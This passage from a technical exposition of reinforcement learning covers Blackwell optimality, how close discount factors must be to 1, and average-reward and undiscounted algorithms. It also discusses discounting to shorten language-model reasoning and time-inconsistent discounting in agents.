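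10 − 1/(1 − γ) = (9 − 10γ)/(1 − γ)

which is zero only at γ = 0.9. In general, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so two policies either have equal values at every γ or swap places finitely often.

With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many stationary policies, and so finitely many crossings. Above the last crossing, no two policies change order, so a policy that is best at any γ in that range stays best as γ approaches 1.

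In the delay problem, where the limit policy is the worst one available, the best stopping time keeps changing as γ approaches 1. Stopping at step t and stopping one step later are equally good at γ = 1 − 1/(t + 2)². These values of γ approach 1 as t grows, so no stopping time remains the best.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that an agent may not find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving the problem at a high γ, even when such a policy exists. Suppose an agent can choose between the reward streams 1, 0, 4 and 0, 4, 0, each followed by zeros. The first stream's discounted total minus the second's is 1 − 4γ + 4γ², or (1 − 2γ)². The first stream is therefore better at every γ except 0.5, where the two tie and the agent could choose either. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, at every discount factor above it, all the best policies are Blackwell optimal. Here it is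 0.5, even though the first stream is among the best at every γ.

### How close to 1 is close enough

No single discount factor is above the threshold for every problem. If an agent must choose between a one-time reward of R now and a reward of 1 at every step, it prefers the repeated reward when the discount factor is above 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 0.9 when R is 10 and 0.999999 when R is a million.

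This can happen even when rewards are small. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of hard cases, one of which amounts to the following game. An agent can do nothing and get 0, or take a reward of −1 to start a series of fair coin tosses. Ten heads in a row earn it 1 per step forever, while any tail sends it back to the start. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth about 1/(1 − γ), and each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning it, so playing is worthwhile only if 1 − γ is below about 1/1,024. The threshold for γ is about 0.99903, or about 0.99999905 if the game requires twenty heads. Each extra toss adds one state and roughly halves the distance between the threshold and 1.

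The same paper gives the strongest general guarantee so far. It requires whole-number rewards, which one can arrange by rescaling fractions, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/q for some whole number q. Let n be the number of states, R the size of the largest reward, and C the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding the half down. Every best policy is Blackwell optimal if

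i < 1/(4 × R × q^(n−1) × C)

The choice between a reward of 10 once and a reward of 1 at every step forever can be modelled with three states and no randomness, so R = 10, q = 1 and C = 6. The guarantee then applies when i is below 1/240, which means γ is above about 0.996, although the true threshold is γ = 0.9. With ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in tenths, the guarantee requires 1 − γ to be below about 5 × 10^−14.

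In the general family of hard cases, i must fall below 1/((2R − 1)q^(n−1)). Any guarantee must therefore include the factor q^(n−1), which comes from long chains of unlikely events. It is not known whether the factor C is also necessary. Without randomness, q is 1 and the factor q^(n−1) disappears, but in the hardest known deterministic cases the gap between the threshold and 1 still shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

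An agent that only needs to get the gain right can use a lower discount factor. For a deterministic process with 100 states and whole-number rewards of at most 10, the theorems of Allamigeon and colleagues give these figures:

| What the best discounted policy must also optimise | Sufficient value of 1 − γ |
|---|---|
| Gain | about 1.5 × 10^−7 |
| Gain and bias | about 6 × 10^−9 |
| Every rung of the ladder | about 10^−31 |

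Standard double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish 1 − 10^−31 from 1, so the last guarantee has little direct use. The first two are demanding but feasible. These values always suffice, but a particular problem may need much less.

### Near ties

Thresholds also approach 1 when two policies have almost the same gain. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two places. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to the second for 0. In the second, it can stay for 2 + θ or move to the first for 3, where θ is small and may be positive or negative.

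If θ = 0, both places pay 2 per step forever, and settling in the first is better because of the rewards on the way, by 2 if the agent starts in the first place and by 1 if it starts in the second. If θ is positive, the second place has the higher gain, and settling there is Blackwell optimal. But an agent that starts in the first place should move only if γ exceeds 2/(2 + θ), which is about 0.995 for θ = 0.01 and 0.9995 for θ = 0.001. As θ shrinks, the γ above which the Blackwell optimal policy is best approaches 1, but at θ = 0 it is 0, because settling in the first place is then best at every γ.

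Such close ties are rare if rewards contain some random variation. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the threshold exceeds 0.999 only about 1% of the time. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) study two-player games without chance moves and add a small random change to every reward. They prove that a variant of policy iteration, which improves a policy round by round, then finds optimal strategies in expected time polynomial in the size of the game, for both average and discounted reward. This result is a good reason not to treat the worst-case thresholds as typical, at least for deterministic problems. An earlier result that they cite rules out the same guarantee for policy iteration when transitions are random.

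An agent that has to learn θ from noisy rewards can't establish that θ is exactly 0 instead of slightly positive, however much data it collects. If it picks the best policy according to its current estimates, it may keep switching policies when θ = 0, because its estimate of θ will sometimes be above 0 and sometimes below.

Boone and Tuynman address this by treating policies as tied when they differ by less than a tolerance that shrinks slowly. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Sampling errors typically shrink faster, as t^(−1/2), so the algorithm eventually recognizes true ties while still detecting real differences. Boone and Tuynman prove that its probability of recommending a wrong policy approaches zero for every rung of the ladder, provided the agent can get from any state to any other.

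But the agent may never know when it has reached the right answer. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after a finite time with a chosen level of confidence only if the process has a unique Bellman optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no change of action in any state looks better, judged first by gain and then by the immediate reward plus the bias of the next state. At θ = 0 there are two such policies, and one of them is to settle in the second place. An agent with this plan values the first place at 2 less than the second, so the extra 1 for moving there doesn't look worthwhile. If the agent is already in the first place, staying one more step looks exactly as good as moving at once, because the reward of 2 only makes up for remaining in the less valuable place. The test compares only single steps, so it doesn't count the 2 that the agent would gain by staying there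 for good.

The condition is the same whether the agent optimises gain, bias or the whole ladder, but the importance of a mistake depends on the objective. If θ = 0.001 and the agent settles in the first location, it loses 0.001 per step. That is a trivial difference in gain, but the undiscounted total loss grows without limit. This problem is therefore well-posed under average reward in a way that it isn't under total reward.

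### Aversion to risk

Blackwell's theorem also relies on the agent maximising expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider agents that score an uncertain total S by

(1/a) ln E[e^(aS)]

where E stands for the expected value and a measures the attitude to risk. A negative a penalises uncertainty, and as a approaches 0 the score approaches the ordinary expected value.

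Discounting makes such an agent's attitude to risk depend on the date. Suppose a = −0.2 and, at every step, the agent can take either a certain 4 or a coin toss for 10 or nothing. Without discounting, the toss is worth about 2.8 under the formula, so the certain 4 is better. But discounting shrinks the stakes of a distant toss, and the agent is nearly neutral towards small risks. At γ = 0.99, its best plan is to switch from the certain 4 to the toss at step 89. At γ = 0.999, the switch comes at step 889.

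The best discounted policy is therefore nonstationary. There are infinitely many nonstationary policies, so the argument from finitely many crossings no longer works. In this example, no policy is best for all γ close to 1, because the best switching date keeps changing as γ approaches 1.

A weaker result holds under the assumption that any state can follow any other in one step. Pitera and Stettner consider the rule that the best discounted policy applies at some fixed step, such as step 50. If γ is close enough to 1, using that rule at every step is optimal for the long-run average version of the risk-sensitive score. In the coin-toss example, the rule at step 50 is to take the certain 4, which is also the better choice in the long run. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the step, so an agent may need a higher γ to have the right rule at step 5,000 than at step 50.

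### Single streams outside finite processes

In a finite process under a stationary policy, the average reward always converges, but without that structure it may not. For example, the turn-taking stream from the previous section has runs of 1s and 0s that keep doubling in length, so its average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

For a single bounded stream, the long-run average exists exactly when (1 − γ) times the discounted total has a limit as γ approaches 1. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) uses the fact that if the average converges, (1 − γ) times the discounted total converges to the same number. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved the converse for bounded rewards. The doubling stream has no long-run average, so geometric discounting with γ approaching 1 can't give it a long-run value either.

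Hutter takes a different limit, fixing the discount weights and letting the agent's age k increase. At each age, he divides the discounted value of all rewards from step k onwards by the sum of the remaining weights, so that a steady reward of 1 always has a value of 1. For bounded rewards and any summable weights that never increase, he proves that the average reward over time and this discounted value have the same limit in any environment where both converge.

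Either limit can exist without the other. Hutter's examples, together with his general theorems, give the following results.

| Stream | Average | Geometric weights | Quadratic weights | Near-harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

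The effective horizon explains the pattern. An average can converge only if each new run is a negligible share of the time elapsed. When that condition holds, a horizon that grows at least in proportion to the agent's age covers more and more runs, so the discounted value converges too. A geometric horizon has a fixed length, so a long enough run eventually fills it, and the agent sees almost all 1s or almost all 0s. The near-harmonic horizon grows roughly as the square of age. At age 1,000 it extends about a million steps ahead, covering about ten doublings, so it can average out even the doubling stream.

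The requirement that weights never increase is also necessary. If the weights are zero at every step where the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a 1, its discounted value is 0 at every age, while its average is 1/2. Hutter gives a subtler case in which the weights shrink roughly as 1/k² but oscillate with ever longer periods. For the stream with runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the oscillations stay aligned with the runs, and the discounted value converges to 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18.

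### Choosing among infinitely many plans

The average and discounted criteria can agree on each stream of rewards and still disagree on the best achievable value. Suppose an agent picks a whole number N, then receives nothing for N steps, 1 per step for the next N steps, and nothing afterwards. To get the highest average over T steps, it should set N to half of T, for an average of 1/2. If it discounts, its total multiplied by 1 − γ is γ^N − γ^(2N). This peaks at 1/4 when γ^N = 1/2, which means N is about 69 at γ = 0.99 and about 693 at γ = 0.999.

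As the horizon grows, the best average approaches 1/2, and as γ approaches 1, the best discounted value approaches 1/4. But whatever N the agent picks, its rewards eventually stop, so its average and its discounted value both approach 0. No single plan achieves 1/2 or 1/4 over an endless future.

*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2008) recounts a result of Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin that rules out this disagreement under an extra condition. If the best average values converge at a common rate from all starting states, so do the best discounted values, with the same limits. The example breaks this condition because the best average for an agent about to start a run of N rewards eventually falls to 0, but takes longer to do so the larger N is.

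Even a common limit doesn't ensure that any plan achieves it. Renault defines a stronger condition, the existence of a uniform value, under which, for any margin ε, a single plan comes within ε of the limit in every sufficiently long problem, so the agent can plan without knowing the horizon. He proves that when a uniform value exists, the best discounted values also approach it, and for each ε, one plan is within ε of the best for every γ close enough to 1. A process with finitely many states always has a uniform value, even if the agent has infinitely many actions.

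Some processes with infinitely many states also have exact Blackwell optimal policies. *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue* (2026) examines a queue with one server and no limit on its length. The best policy depends on a threshold queue length, which is a whole number or infinity and never rises as discounting weakens. Since the threshold can't fall below zero, it changes only finitely many times before settling. The resulting policy is best from every starting length at all sufficiently low discount rates.

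## Search algorithms without discounting

When a Blackwell optimal policy exists, an agent still has to find it. In a problem with finitely many states, the agent can estimate the value of every state and correct the estimates until they stop changing. Discounting guarantees that the estimates converge to the right values, but without it they may grow forever or settle on wrong values.

### The Bellman update

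Suppose V(s) is the current estimate of the best total an agent can get from state s. The Bellman update replaces it with

max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × E(V(s′))]

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E stands for the expected value. Value iteration applies this update to every state, over and over. Each round is a sweep.

Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most D in any state. The immediate rewards are the same for both, and the expected values of the next state differ by at most D, so the two results for any action differ by at most γD. Picking the best action can't widen this gap, so the updated estimates also differ by at most γD. Because γ is below 1, the update shrinks every gap by at least a fixed factor, which makes it a contraction. The correct values are the ones the update leaves unchanged, so if one of the two sets is correct,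 each sweep multiplies the largest error in the other by at most γ, whatever the starting estimates were.

| γ | Sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold | Sweeps to get within 0.01, starting from 0 with rewards between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

The last column grows faster because the initial error can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which also rises with γ. Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the resulting trade-off with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. A higher γ slowed learning, and a lower γ led to policies with a lower average reward.

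### Estimates that grow forever

At γ = 1 the argument only shows that errors don't grow. If every estimate is too high by 5, the update carries the whole 5 over to the next sweep. In most endless problems there are also no finite values to converge to. The machine from the previous section earns 1 per step while it works, breaks with probability 0.1 and recovers with probability 0.4. Starting from 0, value iteration gives these estimates:

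| Sweeps | Working | Broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 8.40 | 6.40 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 80.4 | 78.4 | 2 |

Both estimates soon rise by 0.8 per sweep, which is the machine's average reward, or gain. But the difference between them settles at 2, and an agent needs only differences to choose between actions.

Relative value iteration, which D. J. White introduced in 1963, therefore subtracts a reference value after each sweep, such as the new estimate for one chosen state. If the broken state is the reference, the estimates settle at 2 and 0. Another update gives 2.8 and 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 restores 2 and 0. Once the estimates settle, the amount subtracted in each sweep is the gain.

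Even with subtraction, the estimates may not converge if the process cycles. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The difference between the two rooms' estimates is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and never reaches the correct value of 1/2. Averaging each new estimate with the old one fixes this, here in a single sweep.

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, calculate how fast such methods converge. They measure how far the latest increase in any state's estimate is from the gain. If the agent can get from any state to any other, this distance also limits how much average reward the resulting policy can lose. If the starting estimates are also within 1 of a correct set of relative values, averaging old and new estimates equally guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 per step after about 51,000 sweeps.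 A variant that averages each new estimate with the starting estimate, and gives the starting estimate less weight over time, guarantees the same after 799 sweeps.

They also prove that no method in a broad family can guarantee that the error shrinks faster than 1/k, where k is the number of sweeps. Reducing the guaranteed error a hundredfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many sweeps, whereas with discounting at γ = 0.99 it takes 459 more sweeps. However, the hard cases in the proof have more states than the algorithm has made sweeps. Convergence can be much faster in a small, fixed problem. In the machine example, the error in the difference halves every sweep.

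### Learning values from experience

The part of the value that all states share also makes discounted learning harder. At γ = 0.999 the machine's two states are worth about 800.4 and 798.4. A learning agent has to estimate these values from the rewards it receives, and an error of 1% in either is four times the difference between them.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, suggest subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before learning. In one of their tests, an agent decides which jobs to accept for a group of servers, and the jobs pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. Without centring, the learned values rose from about 27 at γ = 0.9 to 268 at 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999. The first two figures imply an average reward of about 2.7 per step, so the values at γ = 0.999 should have been near 2,700, about twice what the agent had learned when training ended. With centring,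 the learned values stayed below 0.6 and performance didn't fall as γ approached 1.

A simple running average measures the policy the agent is following, which may not be the one it is trying to evaluate. Naik and colleagues therefore also adjust the average using the agent's prediction errors, a technique from *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021).

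Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran larger tests with neural networks, training four standard algorithms on 15 tasks with simulated robots. They scored each algorithm by how much more reward it earned than random actions. On a humanoid robot that the simulator reset whenever it was about to fall, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the algorithms' improvement over random actions by 42% to 75%. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but it left three of the four algorithms worse than random on the same robot. On a swimming robot, however, a high γ multiplied the improvement by about eight for two of the algorithms.

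Centring made the algorithms insensitive to added constants and raised their average scores by 9% to 158%. The 158% comes almost entirely from one algorithm's results on the swimmer task, and without that task the algorithm's average gain is about 7%. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centring. This suggests the large shared value is only part of what makes distant rewards hard to learn from.

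Other researchers drop the discount factor. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) justifies this by arguing that most discounted algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1, and that how close γ must be to 1 depends on an environment the agent doesn't know. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts a popular neural-network algorithm to maximise the average reward. Its motivating example is the swimmer, a task the discounted version can solve only with a carefully tuned γ.

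Centring doesn't suit tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centring turns every reward into 0, and a long route scores the same as a short one.

### Tasks with finite totals

Tasks that end don't need centring, because their undiscounted totals can be finite. If the agent is sure to finish within d steps, value iteration at γ = 1 gives exact values after d sweeps. The first sweep corrects the states one step from the end, the second corrects those two steps away, and so on.

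In *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026) use this structure for problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Each action adds a city, and every complete route leads to the same end state. Value iteration converges without discounting, but there can be too many states to sweep through. Each state records the current city and the cities already visited, so there are about 5 million states for 20 cities and about 10^16 for 50. Davidovich and colleagues therefore study methods that approximate the values from samples.

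The task can also end at random. If each step ends it with probability at least s, whatever the agent does, then 1 − s takes the place of γ and the update is again a contraction.

Total reward can also be finite when the process is not certain to end. In a positive model, which David Blackwell studied in 1967, positive rewards add up to a finite amount under every policy, and every state has at least one action whose reward is not negative. In a negative model, which Ralph Strauch studied in 1966, rewards are never positive, and at least one policy has a finite total reward. If there are finitely many states and actions, both models have a best policy, but standard algorithms can fail to find it.

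Computing totals is harder still if the agent can't observe the full state. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) study agents that also don't know the exact transition probabilities. They show that no algorithm can always decide whether such an agent can guarantee more than a given undiscounted total over an unbounded future, or more than a given long-run average. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed value as closely as desired, because rewards after some date hardly matter. Even then, no algorithm can always decide whether the expected value exceeds a threshold, because approximations may never settle which side of the threshold the value is on.

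### Two faults in a small problem

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, show that problems can arise at γ = 1 even when the agent observes everything and every policy has a finite total reward. Their example contains two separate choices. In one state, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of 1. In another, it can wait for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of −1. After the agent acts in either state, all later rewards are 0.

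In the prize state, collecting the prize immediately gives 1, and waiting gives 0 now plus a state still worth 1, so the two actions look equally good. A policy is greedy if it always takes an action that looks best according to the estimated values. Here a greedy policy may wait at every step and earn nothing, even though the estimates are exactly right. A discount factor γ < 1 would break the tie by making waiting worth only γ.

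In the fee state, the best policy is to wait forever, for a total of 0. Suppose the agent instead pays with a small probability p at each step. The chance that it hasn't paid after n steps is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so for any p > 0 it is certain to pay eventually and its expected total is −1. At p = 0, the total jumps to 0. With discounting there is no jump, because a small p usually delays the fee until it has little weight. At γ = 0.99, the expected total is −0.09 for p = 0.001 and −0.01 for p = 0.0001.

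The two states also illustrate how positive and negative models fail in different ways.

| Method at γ = 1 | Prize state (positive model) | Fee state (negative model) |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration from 0 | finds the correct value, 1 | finds the correct value, 0 |
| Value iteration from a bad estimate | an estimate of 5 stays at 5 | an estimate of −1 stays at −1 |
| Greedy choice with correct values | may wait forever | waits, which is best |
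| Policy iteration | learns to collect the prize | may keep paying the fee |

Policy iteration fails in the fee state if it starts with a policy that pays immediately. Waiting one step and then paying also costs 1, so changing the first action doesn't look like an improvement. To find the improvement, the algorithm would have to compare paying with waiting forever, which it never does.

### Keeping every action possible

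Policy gradient methods change the probabilities of actions in small steps, in whatever direction raises the expected total. They can't work reliably if a tiny change in a probability can make the total jump. Lee and Ryu address this problem by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability.

Under such policies, whether the agent eventually leaves a state for good depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent eventually leaves the fee state at every positive p and stays forever only at p = 0, where the total jumps. If the search excludes zero probabilities, the total changes continuously.

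The usual formula for the direction of improvement weights each state by how often the agent visits it, with later visits discounted. At γ = 1, the number of visits can be infinite. But if totals are finite, a state that the agent keeps returning to can't contribute any reward, because the agent would collect it infinitely often. Lee and Ryu therefore count only visits to states that the agent eventually leaves for good. If δ(s) is the expected number of such visits, the direction of improvement is

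Σ over s of δ(s) × Σ over a of ∇π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ is its rate of change as the policy's parameters change, and Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking that action. In the fee state with p = 0.01, δ is 100.

Lee and Ryu prove that with one version, natural policy gradient, the total never falls from one step to the next. With a constant step size, the gap between this total and the best total available to such policies shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

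However, the best total available to these policies may be lower than the best overall. In the fee state, every policy that might pay gets −1, so the search never reaches 0. This can't happen if rewards are never negative. Any policy close enough to the best one earns almost as much over a fixed number of steps, and later rewards can't reduce its total. In Lee and Ryu's tests on two small grids with nonnegative rewards, natural policy gradient reached the best total. A simpler method that gave every action a minimum probability fell short, but by less as they lowered the minimum from 0.1 to 0.01.

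### Language models

Lee and Ryu developed this theory because most convergence proofs assume γ < 1, while developers usually train language models with γ = 1. In this training, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Often the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 if the answer passes an automated check and 0 if it fails. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1.

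The repair suits this setting well because a language model's final layer gives every token a positive probability, and a single bounded reward keeps totals finite. If the reward is 0 or 1, keeping every token's probability positive doesn't lower the best achievable total. But the proofs treat each state's action probabilities as separate numbers, while a neural network computes them all from the same parameters. Lee and Ryu leave that case to future work.

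Developers also limit the length of a response, which makes the expected total continuous even at zero probability. Small differences in probability can still have large effects. If the fee problem stops after 10,000 steps, the expected total is −0.10 for p = 0.00001, −0.63 for p = 0.0001 and almost exactly −1 for p = 0.001.

### Discounting to shorten reasoning

With γ = 1 and one reward at the end, a correct answer scores the same after 200 tokens as after 2,000. Applying γ = 0.999 to each token changes the scores to about 0.82 and 0.14, so training favors shorter correct answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether discounting can shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate.

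They first prove that, for a finite set of policies and a limit on length, a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible chance of a correct answer and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful responses on average. If a policy succeeds with probability p after L steps on average, its score for γ close to 1 is roughly

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

so accuracy matters most and length breaks ties. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the alternatives. If one policy is right 92% of the time after 500 tokens and another is right 90% of the time after 300, the more accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.99989.

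In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but did not discount the reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 0.5% to 1%, partly because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

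They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, since a strong preference for short answers could make it stop early and lose its ability to reason. They adjusted the number of responses when shorter ones would have given the discounted models less training data, to keep the amounts comparable. They tried several discount factors and kept the one with the shortest responses among those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's accuracy in training.

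| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
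| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in every case, by 13% to 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The results for the two smaller models are more reliable because they average over three training runs and ten evaluations of each. The accuracy gains on the competition problems are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there is fewer than two extra correct answers.

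These experiments show that each model had a suitable discount factor, but they don't show that every γ slightly below 1 would work. When Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for a smaller model, stronger discounting kept shortening its responses but could also make it less accurate. In the main experiments, they capped responses at 4,096 tokens or fewer. A model that reasons for much longer would need a γ closer to 1, because the same discount per token would remove far more of the reward.

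Discounting can also reduce the number of turns in a longer interaction. *GEM* (2025) trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and needs about 5.6 turns.

Researchers have not settled how to apply the discount. Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO, which generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards within the group. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that multiplying rewards by γ^K before this comparison scales groups of long answers differently from groups of short ones. The paper keeps the γ^K formula but gives each mode of reasoning its own base reward and discount factor.

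## Agents that choose again at every step

A good policy is only useful if the agent keeps following it. The algorithms in the previous section assume the agent can decide everything in advance, but an agent with an unbounded future can usually reconsider at every step. It may abandon its plan because its preferences have changed. Even if its preferences never change, it may make an endless series of choices that each look like an improvement but together produce the worst possible result.

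### When preferences change with age

People often change their plans without learning anything new. Many prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. Suppose an agent gives a reward t weeks away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Three years ahead, the $20 is worth about 0.13 and the $50 about 0.31, so the agent plans to wait for the $50. When the $20 becomes available, it is worth 20 and the $50 only 12.5, so the agent takes the $20. The agent's preference switches one week before the $20 is due.

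With a constant discount factor, an extra week of delay shrinks the values of both options in the same proportion, so the agent never switches between them. In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that if an agent always gives the same weight to the same delay, only exponential discounting ensures that it keeps to its plan in every situation.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extend this result to agents whose weights change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α_k such that

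d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

In other words, the weights at any later age must be a multiple of the original ones. Such weights are enough for consistency because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how plans rank. They are also necessary, because whenever the ratio between two dates' weights changes, some pair of rewards will make the agent change its mind. Suppose that at age 1 the agent gives date 11 nine-tenths of the weight of date 10, but at age 10 gives it only half. If the agent can have a reward of 0.7 at date 10 or 1 at date 11, it plans at age 1 to wait for the larger reward, but at age 10 it takes the smaller one.

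Strotz's result follows from this theorem. If weights depend only on delay, every date moves one place up the list of weights each time the agent ages one step. The new weights are a multiple of the old ones only if each weight is a fixed multiple of the next, which makes them geometric. If weights depend only on dates, any list of weights makes the agent consistent, including power weights and a fixed lifetime. An agent with a changing discount factor, like the one in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, is generally inconsistent even though it discounts geometrically at every age, because the weights for γ = 0.9 are not a multiple of the weights for γ = 0.99.

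### Looking a fixed distance ahead

In the delay problem, inconsistent weights can leave the agent with no reward at all. Suppose the agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later steps. At step 0 it can stop for 1/2 or plan to stop at step 1 for 2/3, so it waits. At step 1 it can stop for 2/3 or plan to stop at step 2 for 3/4, so it waits again. It never stops, so it earns 0. Looking 100 steps ahead doesn't help, because the last of those steps always offers the largest reward. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. Such programs rarely seem to fail badly in this way, presumably because few games have rewards like those in the delay problem.

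Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed similar behaviour in a simulation. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps. They detected no inconsistent choices with geometric weights or with power weights tied to dates. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1.8, however, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 once more and then start working towards the 1,000. It earned 792, while agents that always worked towards the larger reward earned 33,000.

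This happened at only one of the 11 values of κ they tried, and their formula doesn't explain it. At κ = 1.8, a reward five steps away has a weight of 0.1, so the reward of 1,000 should have been worth 100 and the agent should have started immediately. Approximations in the planning program may have contributed.

### How much a small inconsistency costs

An agent with nearly consistent weights can't lose much. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss by the agent's original weights, as the value of its best initial plan minus the value of what it actually does. Let Δ_k be the total change in its weights between ages k and k + 1, counting only dates from k + 1 onwards. Choose a small number ε, and let T be the first date from which the remaining value, by the original weights, is at most ε under every policy. Then

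loss ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_(T−1)

Suppose rewards are at most 1 and a computer applies γ = 0.99 with rounding errors that change the weights by a total of one millionth at each step. With ε = 0.01, T is about 917, so the loss is at most about 0.011, compared with a possible total reward of 100. For the agent that looks two steps ahead in the delay problem, each Δ is 1 because a new date comes within its horizon at every step. The bound on the loss is then 2, which is more than the largest possible total reward in that problem.

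Searching to a fixed depth is much safer if the agent also discounts. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most about 0.06 if it looks 50 steps ahead and about 0.0003 if it looks 100. The bound in Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper had an extra term, which they later removed. They also construct a case in which the loss nearly equals the new bound, so the bound can't be tightened much further.

### Planning around later selves

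An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan for this. Someone who expects to want a drink in the evening can pour the alcohol away in the morning. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, each choosing a single action according to its own weights.

In one example, the first player can take the reward stream 4, 0, 0 or let the second player choose between 1, 3, 0 and 1, 1, 3. The first player weights the three rewards by 2, 1 and 2, so it values these streams at 8, 5 and 9 respectively and prefers 1, 1, 3. But the second player weights the last two rewards by 3 and 1, so it would choose 1, 3, 0. The first player should therefore take 4, 0, 0.

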